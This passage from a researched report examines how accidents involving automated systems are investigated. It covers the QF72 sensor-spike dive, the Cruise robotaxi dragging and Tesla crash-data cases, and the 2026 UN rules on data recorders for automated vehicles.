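| 0 s, first spike starts | 50.6° | 2° | 2° (held) |
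| 0.4 s, first spike ends | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 1.2 s, second spike | 50.6° | 2° | 26.3° (current average) |

The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit. When the holding period ended, they went back to using the current average just as the second spike arrived. Even after some smoothing, the resulting value indicated an approaching stall. Two protective functions responded, together commanding 10 degrees of nose-down elevator.

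Because the filter was a written algorithm, engineers could work out which patterns of spikes would get through, then compare the resulting elevator command with the recorded one. The recording alone would probably not have been enough, because a recorder takes readings at intervals and can miss a short spike that falls between them.

The ATSB found the algorithm "generally very effective". Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Normal test flights would almost certainly not have revealed the flaw.

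### Where the bad data came from

The size of the spikes offered a clue to their origin. An ADIRU sends each measurement as a short binary message, with a label for the type of measurement and a number that expresses its value as a fraction of a fixed full scale. The full scale is 131,072 feet for altitude and 180 degrees for angle of attack. If the unit sent the cruising altitude with the label for angle of attack, the computers would read it as

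37,000 ÷ 131,072 × 180 ≈ 50.8 degrees.

This is very close to the recorded 50.6. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably combined the value of one parameter with the label of another.

Investigators could not establish what caused the unit's fault. Bench tests exposed the unit to vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference. None reproduced the fault, but they helped narrow down the explanations. The ATSB judged transmissions from a naval radio station near the aircraft's route, the focus of press speculation, to be an unlikely cause. It had too little evidence to judge whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had caused the fault by striking a chip. It concluded that a rare event of some kind, inside or outside the unit, had probably acted on hardware that was slightly susceptible to it.

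The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of this fault in over 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists the finding that the manufacturer's analysis of possible failures had not identified data spikes.

In terms of the waterworks pump example, Flight 72 combined a faulty sensor with a controller that mishandled the readings, and both were but-for causes of the dive. Even without knowing what had produced the spikes in the data, Airbus could redesign the filter so that such spikes would no longer cause a dive. Investigators of a learned system may likewise be able to recommend an effective remedy without tracing every cause to its origin, provided they can find one cause that someone can fix.

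### What a fixed list leaves out

Much of the method would work for a learned controller. Investigators would still compare redundant sensors to find the false reading, and check whether the controller's response to it matched the recorded command. But if the filter had been a neural network, they could not have found the 1.2-second weakness by reading the program. They would have had to run thousands of spike patterns through a preserved copy and see which ones produced a dive. Such a search takes little computing time, but it can show only which patterns are dangerous, not why the network responds to them as it does.

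The recorder would need to change more. Its parameter list works because engineers know in advance which quantities describe a flight, but a learned system may depend on camera images and on internal states that nobody thought to list. In Tempe, the important internal state was a tracking history that the software kept discarding, and no standard list of vehicle measurements would have included it.

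Images are also far larger than flight data. Acron Aviation's *SRVIVR25™ Series Cockpit Voice and Flight Data Recorders* advertises a rate of 2,048 words per second, which is about 3 kilobytes per second at the usual 12 bits per word. One uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 megabytes, as much as 34 minutes of flight data. Video compression greatly reduces the size, but it usually alters the pixels, which can change the result of a replay as rounding the pump's pressure readings would.

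Recording every internal value of a large network would be even harder, but it may not be necessary. If the record is complete enough for an exact replay, investigators can recompute them afterwards, including values that nobody had thought important.

### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and "relevant internal status data", so that investigators could discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. Someone has to decide which data are relevant before the accident. That is easy enough for a robot with a few sensors and written rules, but it is much of the difficulty in designing a recorder for a large neural network.

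The proposal also differs from Annex 13 in purpose. Winfield and Jirotka consider the recorder essential to establishing accountability and responsibility, which an ICAO investigation deliberately leaves to others. One recording can serve both purposes, as courts sometimes obtain flight data. But a manufacturer that expects its recorder to be used against it has a reason to record as little as the rules allow. The legal protection around flight recorders is part of what makes the aviation system work, and copying only the device would leave it out.

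Trials so far have been small. The RoboTIPS research project set out to design the device and test it in social robots, which interact with people. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues explain that its data would be one part of a wider investigation. By May 2022 the project had built and tested versions for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot used in teaching, and MIRO, an animal-like companion robot. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) presents the resulting specification. These trials show that fitting such a recorder to a simple robot is practical, but they offer little evidence about how well it would help investigators explain an accident involving a large learned model.

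### European guidance on recording AI

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which asks for recordings for accident investigators, covers systems that assist people or work under their supervision. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed new issue for comment, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "advanced automation". With advanced automation, the human user may be at a remote location or not present at all (EASA, 2026). After an accident to an aircraft without a crew, investigators would have no cockpit conversation to listen to and no pilot to interview, so they would depend more on the system's own records.

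The rule proposal of November 2025 could make such guidance binding. It responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that includes record-keeping. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the public consultation has closed, but the agency had not published its replies by September 2026. A second proposal would adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

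In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers, among other things, how they will detect and manage incidents and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. The paper also calls for configuration control, which would help investigators establish the model version, but it does not mention crash-protected recording or a minimum set of data for investigators. Investigators need the exact inputs from one particular moment, which monitoring may not preserve because it can work from summaries and samples.

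The proposed rules may also exclude the systems for which recording matters most. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn in operation among the exclusions. If the summary is right, the rules would not cover a learned replacement for the A330's flight control computers.

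## Cruise and Tesla: crashes where the manufacturer held the data

Official investigators take charge of an airliner's recorders after an accident, but the fullest record of a car crash may be on the manufacturer's servers or in a computer that outsiders can hardly read. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian beneath it, and the company's first briefings left several regulators unaware of the dragging. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a woman. The plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuit had to recover the most detailed record of the crash from the car's computer.

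### The San Francisco collision

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan struck her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

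Cruise (2024) released two investigations of the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical annex. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines, and the table below condenses the result. Times are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
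|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | Car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Car moves off to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
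| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a stop | – |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Cruise's prediction stage was a neural network. It correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the lane before the robotaxi arrived, and the car kept accelerating. It then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, so it took no precautions.

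### Why the robotaxi moved again

After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because it had detected something in the space ahead, not because it was still tracking a person.

When the collision-detection software registered the impact, it used the latest tracking data to work out where the car had been hit. By then the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, and only her raised leg, pointing towards the next lane, was still in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

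The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position and drove on. Exponent called the misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. By Exponent's account, both were but-for causes, because the car would have stayed where it was if the software had been right about either. Losing the pedestrian label made no difference, because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as it would to a collision with a person. The error that mattered was in the position, unlike in the Tempe crash, where the label had determined the predicted path.

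To reconstruct these events, Exponent spent several days at Cruise reviewing the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. The camera footage showed where the pedestrian was, and the log showed where the software had placed her. Wheel-speed and traction-control records gave the timing of the dragging. Exponent also interviewed Cruise's engineers and read the company's analysis of the crash.

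The unredacted text does not mention rerunning the software, so the conclusion that a correct impact location would have produced an emergency stop seems to rest on Cruise's design documents rather than a counterfactual test. This is plausible, because a fixed rule is easier to read from a document than a neural network's behaviour, but a replay with the impact location corrected would have confirmed it.

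Exponent was less convincing on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her at all. It calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a prompt reaction to that first collision would have left about two seconds to spare. Yet Exponent concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first.

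The conclusion makes sense for human drivers. Exponent expected them to need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and over a second more to brake. Koopman objects that Exponent switched between standards of comparison, and that the robotaxi industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people.

### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise had good evidence of the dragging within hours. A 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff did not learn of the video until 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the briefing team planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

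At 10:30 that morning Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The presenter's internet connection kept interrupting the video, and at least two Cruise employees recalled that he paused it after the impact and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the video at 1:40 p.m., and an hour later it filed the written report due within a day of the crash. NHTSA's consent order with Cruise confirms that the video arrived first and the report's narrative was incomplete. The ten-day report also left out the dragging. Cruise did not include the dragging in a report until 3 November, after GM had urged the company to do so.

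It is still unclear how much of the crash video the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the robotaxis, saw that day. Its officials said the footage had ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. Although Cruise had a detailed record of the crash, its security analysts could not determine from the presenter's computer which version he had played.

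San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the full video that afternoon without interruptions. They noticed the second movement, asked about it and had the video replayed several times. The recording was therefore clear enough to show the movement to people who could see all of it.

A week later the DMV requested nine camera views of the whole incident. On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a six-view version that left out the low front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and the pullover. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original video the same day.

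### Penalties and an admission

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the pullover maneuver. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise's chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* mentions a further settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides.

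In the NHTSA settlement, Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith (Products Liability Law Reporter). It made a more serious admission in a criminal case in November 2024. Cruise was charged with providing NHTSA with a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The company accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $500,000. Its deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms, lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

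This admission conflicts with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The law firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. But it published material that embarrassed its clients, including second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. It also found that the paralegal who drafted the one-day report had not known about the dragging. A company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, so the settlement does not show which individuals, if any, meant to deceive NHTSA.

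### The missing Tesla data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on American coverage. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla in Benavides v. Tesla.

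The most important evidence was a file that Tesla called a collision snapshot. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had combined into this file camera video, messages between its electronic units and data from its event data recorder (EDR), which saves speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash. The car sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Electrek (2025) took this sequence from the trial transcript. It also accuses Tesla of years of deception, but this is an inference about motive that the sequence alone does not prove.

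Tesla gave different accounts of the missing data. Corporal David Riso, who led the police investigation, testified that a Tesla technician had told him the file was corrupted. Riso called the technician's sworn statement about trying to retrieve it "untrue", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025). In the lawsuit, Tesla claimed that the data could not be found (FlowingData, 2025). Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording* quotes a CBS News report that Tesla had previously said the video was deleted.

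Riso had kept the computer components from the car. The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover data from the Autopilot computer. Their lawyers also approached a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart and copying their contents. He worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate that let him leave the original untouched. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData, he found the data within minutes, marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

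Computers often delete a file by marking its storage space as free, so the contents survive until something else overwrites them. This made switching on the original unit risky. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Tesla had suggested doing so to see what was left, but the hacker warned that powering it on and updating it could easily destroy evidence.

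The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, reported that the snapshot showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides Leon. At the trial, the plaintiffs used a video of the crash that included data from the Autopilot computer, and their lawyers called it their most important evidence. The hacker did not testify. Such data help locate a fault for the same reason logged inputs did in the pump example. If a system detects a person ahead and neither brakes nor warns the driver, the fault is probably in a stage after detection.

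The deletion in the car has an innocent explanation. PC Gamer, citing the Post, reports that Autopilot computers of the time routinely uploaded their crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion. This does not explain why Tesla failed to produce the copy on its server. *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it*, which also relays the Post's article, reports that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" that copy. That would rule out automatic deletion, but it would not show who was responsible or whether they knew what the file contained.

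In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the accident. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory amount.

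The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence both that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

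### Custody and proof of integrity

A chain of custody records who has held a piece of evidence and what they have done with it. In San Francisco, the police let Cruise take the robotaxi from the scene instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Cruise then extracted the full data itself. In Florida, the police kept the computer, and without it the plaintiffs would have had nothing to recover data from. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman advises that nobody touch the computer after a serious Tesla crash.

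Neither case produced public evidence that anyone had altered the sensor data, but an outsider would have had trouble ruling it out. Exponent stated that it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the material Cruise had provided.

A cryptographic hash could supply part of the missing proof. It is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A car could send the hash of its log to a regulator straight after a crash, and the regulator could later check that the manufacturer had handed over the same file. If the waterworks had deposited a hash of its log at 02:00, nobody could have changed the logged pressure from 3.6 bar to 3.1 bar afterwards without being caught.

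In the Tesla case, a deposited hash would also have shown that the snapshot existed, though not what was in it. It could not have brought back a deleted file, so an independent party would have to hold a copy as well. Nor can a hash reveal that a log was incomplete or wrong when the car created it. For that, investigators need a separate source such as the Volvo modules that confirmed the Uber car's speed. (The next section covers what the law requires cars to record.)

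Investigators also have to be able to read the file. Exponent viewed the robotaxi's data in Webviz, a program Cruise developed, and relied on Cruise's staff and documents to understand the underlying system. Webviz is open source, so anyone can examine how it displays data, but Cruise kept the recordings and the driving software private. Tesla stores its data in a proprietary format, and Koopman called extracting it "super painful" but possible. Routine investigations can't count on hackers to do this, though, because the manufacturer can change the format or encrypt the data with any update.

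The companies that controlled these records had a strong interest in how others interpreted them. In the first hours after the San Francisco crash, before the full video was available, Cruise's chief executive prepared a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise ever showed the clip to regulators, but it shows how early the company was choosing evidence to establish the other driver's fault. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The plaintiffs' experts in Florida also worked for one side, but Tesla could challenge their evidence in court.

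### The case for confidentiality

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. Cruise said it had redacted Exponent's annex to protect confidential business information, and details of how its software fused sensor data or chose manoeuvres could have helped competitors. Crash footage may show injured people and bystanders. Cruise told a contractor who photographed the scene in San Francisco not to share the pictures through the usual channel, and he believed the reason was to protect the pedestrian's privacy.

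Incomplete information can also be unfair to the manufacturer. Early news reports wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the initial collision, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan, so Cruise had good reason to correct them.

These are better arguments for limiting publication than for withholding data from investigators, who can examine trade secrets and private footage under confidentiality rules. Annex 13 makes a similar distinction for cockpit recordings. (OpenAI also set limits on outside investigators in 2026, as a later section describes.)

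Cruise redacted much of Exponent's annex, including the software version, most details of how the software chose its response to a collision, and many pages of the analysis of both the impact and the second movement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the analysis as partially redacted and in some ways incomplete. Readers can see that the software recorded a side impact, but not the tracking data they would need to check why. They can test the claim that the first impact was unavoidable only because Cruise left the car's speeds and the timing of its braking unredacted.

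## The 2026 UN rules on recording automated driving

No public standard specified what Cruise's or Tesla's cars had to record about the software's decisions. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). They require each vehicle to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The DSSAD records whether an ADS was engaged and what it did around defined events.

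The Forum adopted two parallel texts because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and most of that agreement's members approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither text yet requires manufacturers to install anything. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the Regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting all or part of the GTR into their own law, and a country that decides it cannot must tell the Forum why (NHTSA's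 *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026)).

### From crash recorder to DSSAD

Most new cars already have an event data recorder (EDR), as the Tesla in Florida did. Under UN Regulation 160, which covers EDRs in cars and vans, recording starts when the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when a device such as an airbag fires.

Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may not trigger an EDR. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 20 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along, its speed falls to 1,800 × 20 ÷ 1,875 = 19.2 metres per second. This loss of about 3 km/h is well below the trigger threshold, although the collision would probably be fatal.

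The first UN rule to require a DSSAD was Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These control a car's steering and speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. The DSSAD records the date and time of events such as activation, deactivation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Investigators can use this list to establish whether the driver or the system was driving at the moment of impact, but it does not show what the system had detected.

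Under the 2026 rules, the DSSAD records a list of time-stamped events much like the older one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The list includes departures from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The rules also add a requirement to store time-series data, which are repeated measurements over a period, when a trigger such as a collision occurs. These data include the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

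| | EDR | DSSAD, Regulation 157 | DSSAD, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | Sudden change of speed, or a safety device firing | Each listed event | Each listed event; a trigger such as a collision adds time-series data |
| Main contents | Speed, braking and similar data | Event, date and time | Events with times, vehicle motion, sensor information |
| Images | None | None | From 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after, in the drafts of April and May 2026 |
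| What it helps establish | How the vehicle moved and how severe the crash was | Whether the system was driving | Whether the system was driving and how it responded |

Investigators of learned systems would benefit most from a record of the objects the system detected. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB's table of labels and positions was essentially such a record, and only Uber could supply it. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed wording on "detected objects" and how precise the data must be. The UN's informal group on recorders then approved definitions for detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

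The UK's position drew on work by TRL, a British transport research company. Chen and Hynd describe how TRL listed the data available in an automated vehicle and asked its collision investigators to separate the essential items from those that would be nice to have. TRL then drafted a specification for each priority item, limiting the burden on manufacturers, and checked its feasibility against international standards. It also worked through hypothetical accidents to show why each item was necessary.

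TRL's framework compares what the ADS planned with what the vehicle did and with what the manufacturer had claimed about its safety. In the UK, this comparison also matters legally because the company behind the ADS is liable if its system was driving. The framework would reveal a braking command that the brakes did not carry out, or a response that broke the manufacturer's own rules. Its stated objectives do not include explaining why a trained classifier assigned the wrong label.

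### Seven seconds on either side

The requirement to store images was unfinished until late in the drafting. In the March 2026 texts, the field for when images were required was blank. In April, the recorder group agreed to enter "Mandatory" and to set the interval from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). It proposed the same correction for the UN Regulation.

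The final rules very probably still include the images. In May the Forum's working party on automated vehicles received an amendment to the GTR with the same wording and adopted a revised version of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the final changes to the UN Regulation included its data recording specifications, but does not state the interval.

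A fourteen-second recording would have covered most of what investigators needed in the earlier cases. In Tempe, the images would have shown the street for the whole period covered by the NTSB's table. In San Francisco, the recording would have missed the pedestrian's first step into the road and the last 1.8 seconds before the Cruise car's final stop, but it would have shown the car start moving again.

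A fixed window works less well when a situation builds up slowly. The UK's transport department gave the recorder group an example from an NTSB investigation, in which a driver received a first alert lasting 5 seconds, a second lasting 8 seconds, and then a third telling them to put their hands on the wheel. The first alert had therefore begun at least 13 seconds before the third ended. A time-stamped list of alerts could cover this period cheaply, but images from the last 7 seconds could not show what the driver was doing when the first alert appeared. (For a slow process such as the waterworks pump, seconds are the wrong unit altogether.)

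The car also has to detect the collision. Cruise's software misidentified where the impact occurred, but it did detect one, which would have been enough to trigger a recording. If a vehicle brushes a cyclist without detecting the contact, it may overwrite the images within seconds.

The recorder also needs power and working connections for 7 seconds after the crash. In February the group agreed on language for power and communication failures, but it had not decided whether data storage should be fire-resistant, as aircraft recorders have had to be for decades.

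### The dispute over triggers

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary van 30 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Such a trigger would make the DSSAD keep data from near misses as well as collisions. CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, and OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, had submitted their own position on the idea a few days earlier (GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*).

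Near misses are useful to investigators because they are much more common than crashes. If Uber had kept and reviewed every case in which its software changed a pedestrian's label several times at close range, it might have found the problem before anyone died. Since 2021, German law has required the keepers of vehicles with autonomous driving functions to store data on near-accidents as well as accidents.

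Ordinary driving also produces short times to collision. For example, a car might brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, to stop 2 metres behind a queue. When its speed has fallen to 2.8 metres per second, it is 4 metres from the last vehicle and its time to collision is 1.4 seconds. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would record this as a near miss. Adding a minimum speed or requiring hard braking would exclude many of these cases, but each added condition would also exclude some real near misses.

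A time-to-collision trigger would also depend on the perception system whose mistakes investigators want to find, because a vehicle cannot calculate a time to collision with an object it has not detected. If the trigger considered only objects on a predicted collision course, Herzberg would not have set it off until about 1.5 seconds before impact. If she had stepped back before then, the car would have passed her without saving any data. An ADS that doesn't try to avoid a person is at least as important to investigate as one that brakes late, so the trigger would need to be supplemented with an independent source, such as a separate radar or random samples of normal driving.

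The first version of the rules appears not to cover near misses. Notes from the recorder group's meeting in March 2026 list them under a second phase of work, and include requests for clearer concepts and an explanation of how recording near misses would improve safety. The group put second-phase documents on the agenda for its meeting in Berlin on 6–8 October. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Forum expects at least two rounds of amendments in the second phase.

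Industry and regulators have also argued about what should trigger a recording in heavy vehicles. Under the existing EDR rule for lorries and buses, a recording starts when the vehicle makes its last stop, when a safety system activates, or when the vehicle suddenly slows. In May 2026, OICA and CLEPA called all three unreliable signs of a crash. They considered sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for data that the vehicle must store for several months (GlobalAutoRegs, *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles*, 2026). They wanted vehicles to rely on detected collisions, together with either an optional signal from the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

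The associations have a good case, because lorries often brake hard without hitting anything, and a 20-tonne lorry that hits a cyclist at 14 metres per second slows by less than 0.1 metres per second from the impact. Using deceleration to trigger recording would therefore capture many harmless stops and miss some of the worst collisions.

Industry also opposed requiring future EDRs to take ten readings a second, which it called a burden, and preferred two. The group adopted ten because regulators needed that rate to reconstruct accidents. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between readings at two a second, and 2 metres at ten a second. In Tempe, the system's label for the pedestrian changed several times in just over a second, so two readings a second would have missed most of the changes.

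### How much data the cameras produce

In *Shaping the standard* (2026), CLEPA welcomed the new rules but warned that requirements to keep excessive or non-essential data could raise cloud storage costs and make vehicles needlessly complex.

Suppose a car has eight cameras, each with 2 million pixels, and stores 1.5 bytes per pixel. One image from every camera takes up

8 × 2,000,000 × 1.5 = 24 megabytes.

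At 30 images a second, the cameras produce 720 megabytes every second, or about 2.6 terabytes an hour. A one-terabyte drive would fill up in 23 minutes. A 14-second triggered recording takes up about 10 gigabytes, so the same drive could hold 99 of them.

Because a trigger can occur at any time, the car must keep the last 7 seconds of data, about 5 gigabytes, in a buffer that it continually overwrites. After a trigger, it must copy the buffer to permanent storage and add the next 7 seconds.

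Storage costs then depend mostly on the number of false triggers. A car that records only collisions will seldom need more than one or two recordings in its lifetime, and two would take up about 20 gigabytes, a small fraction of the storage in an ordinary phone. Five false triggers a day would produce about 9 terabytes in six months. CLEPA's warning is therefore reasonable for sensitive triggers with uncompressed images, but it is a weak argument against recording collisions.

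### What compression removes

Manufacturers can make the recordings much smaller with ordinary video compression. If each of the eight cameras recorded at 5 megabits a second, 14 seconds of video from all of them would take up 70 megabytes, 1/144 the size of the uncompressed images.

Video compression saves this space by discarding fine texture and slight differences in brightness and colour, and by storing many frames only as changes from neighbouring frames. Viewers would rarely notice the loss, and the compressed video would be enough to show that a pedestrian was lying in front of a Cruise car.

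For a neural network, though, the compressed images are a different input from the originals. A distant person at night may occupy only a few dozen pixels slightly brighter than the background, and compression tends to smooth out that kind of detail. If the network then fails to detect the person in open-loop replay, investigators will not know whether it also missed them at the time of the accident or whether compression erased them. When two labels score almost equally, a small change in the pixels can change which one the network chooses.

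Investigators can partly check whether image compression changes the network's results if the car also recorded its original outputs. They can run the compressed images through the preserved software and compare the new labels and scores with the recorded ones. If they agree closely, the compression probably had little effect in this case. If they differ, investigators may still be able to describe the accident from the images, but they should not rely on counterfactual tests that use them.

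Lossless compression avoids the problem because it preserves the original pixels exactly, though it often saves only about half the space. The car could also store images as the network received them. Many networks work on scaled-down images, and halving the width and height cuts the data to a quarter, or about 2.5 gigabytes for the 14 seconds in the example.

Investigators could not have fully replayed the Tempe crash from images alone, whatever their quality. Nearly all the labels came from the lidar, so a full replay would also have required its laser measurements. Any system that combines cameras with other sensors likewise needs the data from those sensors for a full replay.

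### Cheap records of internal states

The ADS's intermediate results take up far less space than its images. Suppose the software tracks 200 objects and stores 50 numbers for each one, including its position, speed, size and a confidence score for every possible label. At 4 bytes per number and ten updates a second, this comes to 0.4 megabytes a second. Suppose the software also considers 100 possible paths at each update, with 50 points per path and four numbers per point. Storing all the paths, including the rejected ones, adds 0.8 megabytes a second.

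Fourteen seconds of both would take up about 17 megabytes, one six-hundredth the size of the uncompressed images. A car could store these results continuously, because a one-terabyte drive would hold about 230 hours of them.

These figures are also illustrative, but storage would be a good reason to leave such data out only if the figures were wrong by a large factor. Confidence scores would have helped the NTSB explain the changing labels in Tempe. Rejected plans would show whether the software had considered braking and, if it also stored the score it gave each plan, why it preferred another path. The published summaries of the UN drafting papers mention detected objects, but not confidence scores or rejected plans.

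A list of detected objects cannot replace images, because it omits anything the system missed. Some end-to-end networks produce no such list, so a record of their exact inputs matters even more.

### Access to the recording

UN guidance allows manufacturers to store DSSAD data in the vehicle or elsewhere. Either way, the data must be readily available and retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). If the vehicle has manual controls, its display must show when the automated feature was switched on and off, with restrictions on who can see the exact times.

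A public standard for the interface would make data easier to recover than it was in the Tesla case, but the standard specifies only how to connect to the recorder. Investigators would also need documentation of what each value means, as readers of flight data do, and they would need the software to run a replay.

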